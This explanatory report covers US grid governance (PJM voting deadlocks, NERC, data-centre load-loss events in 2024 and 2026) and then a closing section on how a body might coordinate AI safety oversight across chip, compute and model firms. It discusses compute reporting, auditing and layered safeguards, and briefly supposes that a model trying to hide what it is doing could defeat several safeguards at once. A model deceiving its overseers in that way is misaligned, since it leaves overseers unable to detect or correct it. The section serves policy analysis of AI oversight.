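In October 2011 the members voted on the demand curve for PJM's capacity auction, which sets how much PJM will pay for each level of reserves. They had six options, including keeping the existing curve. Yoo and Blumsack obtained the votes of each company:

| Option | Likely effect on prices | Score (3.335 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing curve | None | 0.336 |
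| Package 1, from PJM's staff | Higher | 2.300 |
| Package 10 | Higher | 1.787 |
| Package 11 | Lower | 2.301 |
| Package 12 | Lower | 2.561 |
| Package 13 | Lower | 3.113 |

All six failed, and the existing curve was the least popular of all. Yoo and Blumsack built a model to test whether this result was predictable. They assumed that companies vote for whatever earns them the most in the capacity market. If capacity falls α percent short of the target, with α between 0 and 4, the price in their model is

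p = b + (α/4)(a − b)

where a is the highest price on the curve and b is the price when capacity just meets the target. Raising either a or b raises p, which helps everyone who sells capacity and hurts everyone who buys it.

All the generation owners sell capacity, and all the distributors and end-use customers buy it. Of the 12 transmission owners that took part, 11 also owned power plants and served retail customers. Yoo and Blumsack judged from the size of these businesses that nine would side with the sellers and three with the buyers. They also expected support for the sellers from eight of the 45 other suppliers, companies that earn capacity payments by getting customers to cut their demand. The two sides' voting strength was therefore

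- sellers: 1 + 9/12 + 8/45 = 1.928
- buyers: 1 + 1 + 3/12 = 2.25

Blocking a proposal takes only 1.665, so each side could stop anything the other wanted. The remaining 37 other suppliers, mostly traders and financial firms, couldn't break the deadlock. Even if all of them had joined the buyers, the total would have been about 3.07, too low to pass a proposal.

Some companies did not vote as the model predicted. Four of the 15 generation owners backed Package 13, as did one transmission owner and two of the demand-cutting companies that the model had put with the sellers. The sellers then needed six more votes to block it, and they got them from traders and financial firms with little direct interest in capacity prices.

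Yoo and Blumsack concluded that PJM's voting rules made it "virtually impossible" for members to reform the capacity market. Their model treats each vote separately, so it leaves out deals in which one company supports another's proposal in return for later support. It also covers only one issue, on which sellers and buyers have directly opposed interests. Members may agree more easily on technical rules.

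The same researchers, Yoo and Blumsack, simulated other voting systems in *RTO Governance and Capacity Market Outcomes* (2020). New York's operator requires only 58 percent of the vote to pass a proposal and weights the sectors slightly differently. Under its rules, Package 13 would have passed and lowered the capacity price by about 2.3 percent. PJM's members deadlocked over the curve again in 2014 and 2018. Because the members could block each other's proposals, the 2014 decision fell to PJM, which filed its own version of the curve with FERC. FERC accepted it.

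PJM's version favoured higher reserves than the buyers wanted, but Yoo and Blumsack estimate that this explains only 2 to 4 percent of PJM's excess capacity. Customers paid for that excess, which later helped PJM through Winter Storm Elliott.

### Criticism of private control

Welton, a law professor, calls most American operators private membership clubs in which established companies write the rules for their own industry. She argues that they have been slow to accommodate batteries, small solar systems and customers who are paid to use less power. FERC observed in 2002 that four of PJM's five sectors would benefit from higher demand. State consumer advocates have no vote in most regions, and their largest share of the vote is 8 percent, in MISO. In PJM they share a sector with large industrial customers.

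Mergers make it harder for the sectors to check one another, because one holding company can own both power plants and retail utilities. In 2015, ten companies controlled all or part of more than 77 percent of the generation needed to meet PJM's peak demand. Affiliated companies are supposed to act separately, but PJM's lower committees recorded only vote totals when Welton wrote, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they did.

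Welton also doubts that independent boards correct this bias. The boards care most about avoiding blackouts, which they would be blamed for, and about keeping transmission owners from leaving. She argues that self-regulation works when existing companies expect to keep their place in the industry. But climate policy requires some of them to shrink, and they can use their votes to resist. She proposes giving operators fewer duties, strengthening state and federal oversight, restraining mergers, and considering public ownership.

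Welton cites the 2011 votes as evidence that supermajorities block reform, but they blocked it in both directions. No end-use customer or distributor voted for the two packages that would have raised prices, and those two sectors were enough to defeat them. She also accepts that this form of governance has kept the grid reliable. A board preoccupied with blackouts may supervise dispatchers well even if it judges climate policy poorly.

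The case for member votes is that companies know their plants and lines better than FERC does and can predict whether a rule will work. Roberts (2022), in *Comment on Shelley Welton, Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era*, adds that committee meetings produce evidence FERC can use. In 2020, FERC rejected a proposal from New England's operator because a study that members had requested showed it would cost more than it was worth. Roberts, a Sierra Club lawyer, agrees with Welton that operators can't be trusted to govern themselves, but thinks FERC has enough power to control them. She also points out that customers have even less say over an integrated utility that doesn't belong to an operator.

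FERC's review has gaps. FERC can accept or reject a section 205 filing but has little room to rewrite it. If its commissioners are still evenly split after 60 days, the filing takes effect anyway, as a major change to PJM's capacity market did in September 2021. A federal appeals court also ruled in 2004 that FERC can't replace an operator's board. Other lawyers want stronger checks. Tepper and Caiazzo (2022), of the Massachusetts attorney general's office, called Welton's case compelling in *Comment on Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era*. Walters and Kleit (2023) see a "democracy deficit" in *Grid Governance in the Energy-Trilemma Era* and propose opening operators' proceedings to more people, tracking their agendas better and strengthening review by FERC and the courts.

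### The dispute over NERC

NERC raises a similar problem on a national scale, because the companies that must obey its reliability standards also vote on them. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) judges NERC by three conditions under which scholars expect self-regulation to work: the industry knows much more than the government, its members have reasons to police one another, and its interests match the public's.

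They think NERC once met these conditions fairly well. Integrated utilities could charge customers for reliability improvements, and each had reason to watch its neighbours because one company's failure could black out the rest. Scholars have described nuclear power companies as "hostages of each other" because they would all suffer from one company's meltdown. Competition weakened these incentives. An independent generator that spends more on reliability may lose business to cheaper rivals, and after a blackout each company can blame another.

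Macey and colleagues still consider NERC's engineering expertise strong, though less so for newer equipment such as the inverters that connect solar plants and batteries. They also argue that its voting system favours the old utilities. An integrated utility can vote as a generator, a transmission owner and a retail supplier, while a solar developer usually votes only as a generator. The utility may also influence two more of NERC's ten voting segments through the regional bodies and system operators that vote in them. Macey and colleagues would reserve about a third of NERC's board for public representatives, redraw the segments, set up an independent review committee, and give FERC more authority.

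First and Faugust (2025) judge the system more favourably in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. Both are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, and they say it has adapted because FERC has kept pushing it. In one 2023 order on inverters, FERC gave NERC more than 60 instructions about what new standards should contain. In 2022 it refused to let NERC report less about minor violations or drop the minimum audit frequency for the most important operators.

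Both articles fault NERC for acting slowly on cold weather. After the 2011 freeze, NERC started work on a cold-weather standard, then dropped it because one of its committees had ranked extreme weather a "low priority". First and Faugust call this "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's record. No binding standard was in place when the Texas grid nearly collapsed ten years later.

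NERC has since made it harder for companies to stall new standards. In 2023 FERC approved a rule that lets NERC's board order a new standard in extraordinary circumstances if the usual process fails. In 2024 companies repeatedly voted down a standard on keeping inverters connected during disturbances, partly over exceptions for older equipment. The board then used its special powers to call a technical conference, and a revised draft passed. It intervened again in 2025 over cold weather. These cases, which came after most of the evidence that Macey and colleagues reviewed, suggest that a deadline from FERC and a board able to act on it can overcome companies' resistance to a new standard, but only if FERC notices the problem first.

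### The threat to leave

Most utilities join an operator voluntarily and can leave with notice, as LG&E/KU did with MISO. Roberts thinks this limits how far FERC can go in reforming governance, because a rule that took too much power from transmission owners could drive them away. Some states, including Ohio and Virginia, reduce this risk by requiring their utilities to belong to a regional organisation.

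The western US shows what can happen when important members leave. Peak Reliability took over as coordinator for most of the western grid in February 2014, after the Southwest blackout. It was independent of the utilities and had legal authority to give them orders, but its money came from agreements they could end.

In December 2017 Peak and a PJM subsidiary announced that they would explore setting up a power market in the West. California's system operator already ran a market there and hoped to expand it. In January 2018 the California operator gave notice that it would leave Peak, become its own coordinator and offer the service to others at a lower price. Utilities across the West began to sign up. With fewer customers left to share its costs, Peak would have had to charge the rest more, giving them another reason to leave. Peak decided in July 2018 to close.

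Peak handed over its last areas in December 2019, mainly to California's operator and the Southwest Power Pool. The utilities had saved money, but the West no longer had one organisation watching nearly all of its grid. The region was still protected because NERC's standards required every utility to have a coordinator, although each could choose which one. The new coordinators also had to show that they were competent before they could start.

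### The governors and PJM's board

State governments can also put pressure on a system operator by threatening to withdraw their utilities. At PJM they have an advisory committee but no vote, and they face angry customers when bills rise. After the capacity price jumped from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC in December 2024. PJM settled the following month by agreeing to a price cap of about $325 for the next two auctions.

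In May 2025 PJM's members declined to re-elect two board members, including the chair, Mark Takahashi. PJM later asked FERC for more time to find candidates for the vacancies, as RTO Insider reported. In July a bipartisan group of nine governors asked to nominate candidates for the two seats, although PJM's rules gave them no right to do so. In September several of the governors met in Philadelphia to press for a larger role, and Governor Shapiro said Pennsylvania might leave if PJM didn't change.

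Leaving would be difficult. Pennsylvania would need another organisation to balance its grid and, because its lines would still be connected to the rest of the region, an agreement with PJM on managing flows across the new border. It would also lose easy access to the reserves of a dozen other states. But PJM had reason to take the threat seriously, because the region would be much weaker without one of its largest exporters of power.

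In January 2026 the White House and governors from the region jointly urged PJM to extend the price cap and buy new capacity under 15-year contracts. PJM's board announced its backstop plan the same day. The board had been considering for months how to serve data centres, so the governors may have affected the timing and terms more than the decision itself.

Giving the states seats on PJM's board would make PJM more accountable to the public, but it would also bring the states' disagreements onto the board. Pennsylvania exports power and Virginia imports it, so their interests in the same rule can conflict. A governor who faces an election may also prefer a low capacity price now to better reserves in three years.

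### Public operators in California and Britain

California gave its governor control of its operator after the power crisis of 2000-2001. The governor appoints the five people on the board, with the state senate's approval. Staff publish proposals and take comments from anyone, and the board decides without a membership vote. FERC tried to replace this board, but the court stopped it in 2004. Welton credits the arrangement with helping California bring clean energy onto its grid. However, other western states were unwilling to put their utilities under a board that California's governor had chosen. In September 2025 California passed a law allowing an independent regional organisation to take over governance of the shared western market.

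In Britain, the concern was that National Grid, which ran the system and owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, could profit by recommending more lines. Anaya and Pollitt looked abroad for lessons on regulating National Grid and found that the American model seemed successful but had some problems with operators' own costs. The government later bought the operator for £630 million and in October 2024 turned it into the publicly owned National Energy System Operator, which also helps plan the gas network.

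The new operator is a public corporation with its own board and a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator. Energy companies fund it through charges that customers ultimately pay. Ministers don't direct its daily operations, but it must take account of their energy strategy. Industry panels still recommend changes to many of the technical and commercial rules, and Ofgem makes the final decision on the important ones. Britain's transmission owners can't threaten to take their lines elsewhere, because their licences require them to work with the national operator.

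The change soon proved useful. In March 2025 a fire at a National Grid substation cut off power to Heathrow Airport, and the government and Ofgem asked the operator, which National Grid had still owned a year earlier, to investigate. The operator's report found that tests in 2018 had detected moisture in the equipment that failed and that National Grid had not dealt with it.

Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the operator now advises the government that owns it. In November 2024, about five weeks after the transfer, it told ministers that their target of clean power by 2030 was achievable, though very challenging. Its engineers may well have believed this, but outsiders will find it easier to judge the operator's independence when it tells a government that a favoured policy won't work.

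## Can system operators control the risk from AI data centres?

Until 2026, American reliability rules applied to companies that produce, carry or deliver electricity, not to their customers. Large data centres have made it hard to keep exempting customers. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing nearly 3,900 megawatts from the grid, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors, within about 90 seconds of an ordinary line fault. PJM, which runs the grid there, had no rule in its tariff requiring data centres to stay connected. PJM, NERC and FERC are now trying to extend their rules to data centres.

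### Why a data centre leaves the grid

When a short circuit hits a high-voltage line, the voltage nearby collapses until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Most customers notice a flicker at worst, but computers are more sensitive. Manufacturers commonly follow a design guide, the ITIC curve, under which a computer's power supply has to survive a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. Data centres therefore have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the servers to batteries or a spinning flywheel almost instantly.

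How long a data centre stays off the grid after a voltage dip depends on its backup equipment, according to NERC's January 2025 review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Battery systems usually switch back once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. Flywheel systems start a diesel engine, which typically powers the site until staff reconnect the site to the grid by hand. Some data centres also count voltage dips, and if the controls detect three within a minute, they move the site to its own generators until someone switches it back. This is a sensible precaution for one site, since repeated dips may mean a longer outage is coming and the batteries last only long enough to start a generator.

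When data centres disconnect, power plants keep producing the electricity that the data centres were using, so generators speed up and frequency rises, the reverse of what happens when a plant fails. Voltage also rises, as it did in Spain in 2025, because the lines carry less power. Every generator on the interconnection helps to absorb the change in frequency, but the rise in voltage is greatest near the data centres, where it can cause more of them to disconnect.

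### Northern Virginia in 2024 and 2026

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, as they normally do in case a fault is temporary. The initial failure and each attempt to reconnect caused a voltage dip, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The dips cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal and lasted at most 66 milliseconds each. The breakers cleared every fault correctly.

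The third dip came 16 seconds after the first and triggered the counters. Of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost in total, about 1,260 disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the loss was spread over about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts. The utility's and the data centres' controls both worked as their owners intended, but grid operators had not anticipated their combined effect. If the utility had waited a full minute before the second round of attempts, the counters might never have reached three.

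A similar event removed another 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Dominion, the utility that owns the line, presented its preliminary findings to PJM's members alongside Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. It blamed overheating from badly tightened bolts. The line's controls again repeatedly tried to restore it, this time over 81 seconds. A first wave of data centres using 2,970 megawatts left the grid, which raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 megawatts followed. Dominion put the net loss at 3,869 megawatts, or 22 percent of the demand in its area.

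| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,870 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Recovery | Frequency normal after about 4 minutes | Imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes |
| Return of the data centres | Hours later for most | Within 30 minutes |

PJM's exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in 30 seconds as the surplus flowed into neighbouring systems. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. Dispatchers ordered plants to produce less and brought the imbalance within limits well before NERC's 30-minute deadline.

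In August, PJM said the grid had not suffered significant reliability impacts. By November, when it wanted FERC to approve new rules, it described the same kind of event as a serious threat. Both statements can be true, because little went wrong in July but the next event could be larger. Dominion's figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger. The two main clusters of data centres in Northern Virginia can use up to 6,434 megawatts between them. If frequency started at 60 hertz, a loss of 3,869 megawatts raised it by 0.092 hertz, so losing both clusters might raise it by about 0.15 hertz. That is much smaller than the 0.7-hertz fall that nearly brought down the Texas grid in 2021.

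Voltage is the greater worry. In July, the second wave of data centres left the grid because the first wave's departure had raised the voltage, and each departure makes the next more likely. The N-1 rule also becomes harder to apply, because the fault that planners had treated as the loss of one line also removed nearly 3,900 megawatts of demand.

### NERC's alerts and FERC's deadline

NERC began analysing unexpected losses of computing load in 2022, according to a resolution by its board (NERC, 2026). The January 2025 review advised utilities to consider data centres when setting up automatic reclosing. It also raised the question of whether large customers should have to register with NERC, which would make them subject to its standards.

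In September 2025 NERC sent utilities and operators a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for handling computing loads. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* summarises a January 2026 NERC review, which found that cryptocurrency miners in Texas had also cut their demand sharply after faults, although operators had expected them to stay connected.

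On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind. It was only the third in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions", including collecting data on each site's protection settings, studying what would happen if many sites disconnected at once, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with data centres. Recipients had to report on their progress by 3 August, but didn't have to take the actions and faced no penalties if they declined. NERC addressed the alert to planners, transmission owners and operators. Data-centre owners, who controlled the protection settings, were not registered with NERC and did not have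 to respond.

FERC then imposed deadlines. On 18 June it told PJM that its tariff lacked requirements for large loads on riding through disturbances and on how quickly they could change their demand. On 16 July it ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that the commission wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The largest event so far occurred on 22 July.

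NERC first proposed to register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more that connected at 60 kilovolts or above. After receiving comments, NERC (2026) raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts in a revised version published in August. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. They may have been easier to agree on than the inverter standard that companies kept rejecting in 2024, because they imposed duties largely on parties other than the companies voting.

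### What NERC and PJM would require

NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The table gives NERC's requirements as they stood in the August drafts, which *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarised for ERCOT's members. PJM's requirements come from PJM (2026).

| | NERC's first standards | PJM's tariff change |
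|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW connecting at 100 kV or more, plus their utilities and grid planners | Computing sites of at least 50 MW in PJM's region |
| Main duties | Supply models and operating data, obey operating instructions, record faults, coordinate protection settings | Stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances |
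| Starting date | From 2027, if FERC approves | 16 January 2027 for new sites, if FERC approves |
| Existing sites | Depends on NERC's implementation plan | One year from the starting date, or from the start of commercial operation if later |

NERC's standards would give coordinators much the same authority over a data centre that they have over a power plant. PJM's Christopher Pilong told a FERC conference in October that dispatchers already work with companies they know will follow instructions, and that they need the same assurance from data centres (PJM, 2026).

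An instruction could not have helped on 22 July, because the first wave of load dropped off within half a minute of the fault. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that such drops leave little or no room for a real-time response. The data centre's controls have to be set correctly in advance, as was also true of the relays in the Southwest blackout of 2011. NERC's first standards would give planners those settings, but they do not set a minimum requirement for riding through a disturbance. NERC has left that to a second group of standards, which it expects to develop in 2027.

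PJM's proposal would fill this gap sooner. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting and operating. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following it. Two other system operators, MISO and ERCOT, and two of PJM's members, Dominion and AEP, had already put forward ride-through requirements when PJM (2026) presented its own in September.

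### FERC's ruling on curtailment

PJM has had more difficulty deciding who goes without power during a shortage. Its board expected large new customers to add about 70,000 megawatts of demand by 2038, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), and its capacity auctions were already falling short. Data centres also use power almost constantly, which leaves fewer weeks of low demand in spring and autumn for repairing plants and lines. In mid-October, unusually hot weather during the repair season forced PJM to use emergency procedures.

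*PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July PJM announced a registry of data centres and other large users whose power it could curtail in a shortage. The plan included "bring your own new capacity" rules and an interim service for large customers. Customers without matching new generation would face curtailment.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, saying that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States, not FERC, regulate retail sales, and a data centre usually buys its power from a local utility on terms that the state oversees. Even in an emergency, PJM lets the utility choose which circuits to disconnect. The rejected plan would have brought PJM closer to deciding which retail customers got less reliable service.

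NERC has a firmer legal basis for its proposals. The 2005 reliability law covers everyone who uses the high-voltage grid, so NERC can regulate how a data centre behaves during a fault without going through the utility. But NERC's standards can't require anyone to build power plants, so they would not solve PJM's shortage. The legal basis for PJM's ride-through rule falls somewhere in between. The rule is a technical condition for using the grid, like those generators already meet, but PJM wants to apply it through its tariff to customers that often have no direct contract with PJM. FERC's June order suggests one way around this, since it refers to requirements for the "transmission customer taking transmission service on behalf of the large load", which is usually a utility.

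The June orders also went to other operators. FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, but it put the operators on what *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) calls a "short leash". Five of them filed tariff reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, which would restore a little of the joint planning that an integrated utility could do. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, more transparent costs and their own rules for customers who bring capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC will have to decide whether those rules avoid the faults it found in PJM's.

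The legal dispute could matter less if data centres voluntarily use less power when supply is short. PJM is working with the company Emerald AI and several data centres, including an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia, to test whether the centres can do this by postponing some computing jobs.

### The owners' objections

Data-centre owners have objected most strongly to curtailment. When PJM suggested a compulsory class of interruptible service in 2025, they called it discriminatory and said PJM lacked the authority to impose it. PJM then dropped the requirement. FERC raised both concerns in its October ruling on the later plan.

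On ride-through, data centre owners told NERC that their sites had moved to backup power because of disturbances on the grid, as their protection systems are designed to do. The servers can't tolerate a deep dip in voltage, and the cooling equipment is sensitive too. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, replied that data centres should not disconnect after a fault that the grid has cleared normally. "These data centers are too sensitive," he said, as quoted in Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026).

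Agreement is possible here, because batteries can protect the servers during a voltage dip and the site can resume drawing grid power soon afterwards. Most of the damage in 2024 came from sites that did not resume drawing grid power promptly. NERC's working group on large loads therefore wants the next standards to cover how quickly a site's demand recovers after a fault, as well as which disturbances it must withstand.

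Existing sites are harder to change because suppliers build many of the controls into their equipment. An owner may be able to change a dip counter easily but may have to replace a flywheel system. PJM has offered a year's grace and help with the transition, and NERC's working group has suggested separate treatment for sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements. PJM's David Souder argues that requirements need to be in place before new data centres connect.

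The higher registration thresholds also reduced the burden on smaller sites, but they may leave a gap. The load lost in 2024 averaged only about 25 megawatts per connection point. NERC's definition would probably capture many of these connection points, because it can combine several buildings and connection points into one site. But if owners registered each building separately, hundreds of megawatts could stay outside the rules while responding to the same voltage dip.

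Utilities also have some responsibility. In January 2025, NERC advised them to consider data centres when configuring automatic reclosing, yet the line that failed in July 2026 still went through a sequence much like the one in 2024. A longer pause between reclosing attempts would cost data-centre owners nothing, but would keep lines out of service longer after temporary faults.

### From first warning to binding rule

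If FERC accepts PJM's date, a binding ride-through rule will apply to new data centres in the region 30 months after the July 2024 event, and to sites already operating after 42 months. For new sites, that is four to five years after NERC's first analysis in 2022. A national ride-through standard will take longer, because NERC still has to write it and FERC has to approve it.

| Problem | First major event | First binding rule | Time taken |
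|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reliability rules | August 2003 | June 2007 | 46 months |
| Plants unprepared for cold | February 2011 | April 2023 | About 12 years |
| Data centres leaving the grid | July 2024 | January 2027, if FERC accepts | 30 months |

The response to data centres has been faster than earlier responses. After the 2003 blackout, Congress had to pass a law before anyone could enforce reliability standards, but this time FERC could order NERC to write them by a deadline. FERC also had a recent precedent from solar and wind plants. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, five years before NERC's board intervened over a national standard.

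But data centres are growing faster than the power plants in those earlier cases. The largest loss rose from 1,500 to nearly 3,900 megawatts in two years. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing loads and expects to add up to 30,000 more by 2030. Sites already running would have until January 2028 to comply. Until then, PJM depends on owners to change their settings voluntarily, on utilities to enforce their own connection rules, and on its dispatchers to rebalance the grid after each event.

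## What would a body coordinating AI safety across separate firms have to do?

Building a large AI model involves making specialised chips, running data centres that house tens of thousands of them, and designing and training the model. Suppose a law put these three activities under separate owners, as electricity restructuring did with power plants and transmission lines. Chip makers would sell to compute firms, compute firms would rent capacity to model firms, and no model firm could own the computers it used.

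Google is the AI company closest to an integrated utility. It designs its own AI chips, runs data centres full of them and trains the Gemini models. Amazon also designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, though it rents much of its capacity to others. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, which both invested in it, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers under a similar arrangement as it grew. Nvidia makes most of the chips that other companies use.

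Google's managers can stop a training run, read the hardware's logs and remove a model from all the company's data centres without outside approval. Separate firms would have to negotiate each of these steps or take orders from a coordinator. The table lists five tasks that grid coordinators do and what each would involve in AI.

| Grid function | Equivalent in AI | Data needed | Authority needed | Does it transfer? |
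|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the whole system | Knowing who is training and running large models, and where | Chip sales, compute use, test results | Compulsory reporting | Partly. Compute is easy to count, but capability isn't |
| Setting a safety margin | Keeping risk acceptable if any one safeguard fails | Tests of safeguards, singly and together | Binding standards | The principle does, but not the precise calculation |
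| Issuing instructions | Ordering firms to pause training or withdraw a model | A current list of where models run | Legal power over model firms and compute firms | Yes, while the model stays on known computers |
| Investigating events | Reconstructing how a model or safeguard failed | Logs from every firm involved | Power to demand records and question staff | Yes |
| Planning ahead | Having safeguards ready before models need them | Plans for clusters and training runs | Power to delay a run | Partly. Better algorithms can arrive without warning |

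### What compute firms can see

The idea of using compute firms for oversight owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that governments treat these firms as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering. The firms would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what large customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. Few companies can supply computing on the necessary scale, and they already record usage for billing.

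A compute firm can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a model firm rents 20,000 chips from a compute firm for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed on average. The training run would use about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If the model firm rented the same capacity from a second compute firm and used both for one model, the total would be about 1.24 × 10²⁶. The model would be over the threshold, but each compute firm would see only its half of the run. Heim and colleagues therefore want compute firms to keep records in a standard form that someone can combine.

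A coordinator could also check these records against one another, as a grid operator's state estimator does with meter readings. If chip makers had sold 500,000 chips to a country's compute firms and the firms could account for only 450,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 50,000. Electricity use would provide another check, because large clusters use a lot of power.

These records show how much computing a customer used but little about the model. Heim and colleagues thought compute firms could probably recognise large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and distinguish it from running a finished model. But without seeing the customer's code or data, a compute firm couldn't verify what went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the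 chip, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

Reinforcement learning could make it harder for a compute firm to tell training from ordinary use. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It spends much of the time generating answers, so it can look like a finished model serving customers.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and proposals since then have relied more on inspectors inside the AI firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to models' internals, training processes, staff and decisions about compute. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

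Anthropic has taken some steps toward this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents.

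A coordinator would need evidence from both model firms and compute firms. An evaluator inside a model firm could learn what a training run was for, while the compute firm's records would show whether the model firm had declared all its runs. Separate ownership would help because the firm keeping the records wouldn't be the one under inspection, though the compute firm would still have a reason to be lenient with a large customer.

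### A margin for failed safeguards

The N-1 rule has a natural counterpart in AI. A model should remain acceptably safe if any one of its safeguards stops working.

Suppose a developer's model, though trained to refuse dangerous requests, fails to refuse 10 percent of them. A separate filter misses 5 percent, and staff who monitor accounts miss 20 percent. If the failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 in 1,000, dangerous requests get past all three safeguards. Now suppose the standard allows no more than 1 in 100 to get through with any one safeguard out of service. Without the filter, the share rises to 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 in 50, so the system fails the standard even while all three safeguards are working. The developer could meet it by improving its monitoring until staff missed only 10 percent.

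The weak point is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. A request worded to get past the model may also get past the filter, and a model that tries to hide what it is doing could defeat several safeguards at once. Grid operators face a similar problem when one gas pipeline supplies several power plants, but they know which plants each pipeline feeds. They also have equations that predict where power will flow after a line fails. AI developers have no comparable equations, so a coordinator would have to set the margin from tests and judgement, and probably make it much wider than it would like.

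### The search for an equivalent of frequency

Anyone on a grid can measure its frequency with a cheap instrument and get nearly the same answer as everyone else. Frequency also has a known safe range. AI has no measurement like this, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a candidate.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ) after reading everything before it, its average loss over N tokens is

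L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ)

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on a set of its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. The figures below come from OpenAI by way of overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

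| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea in a post on 30 November. But the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

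Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The details are in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The most important problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that the loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the scale of general capability that Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

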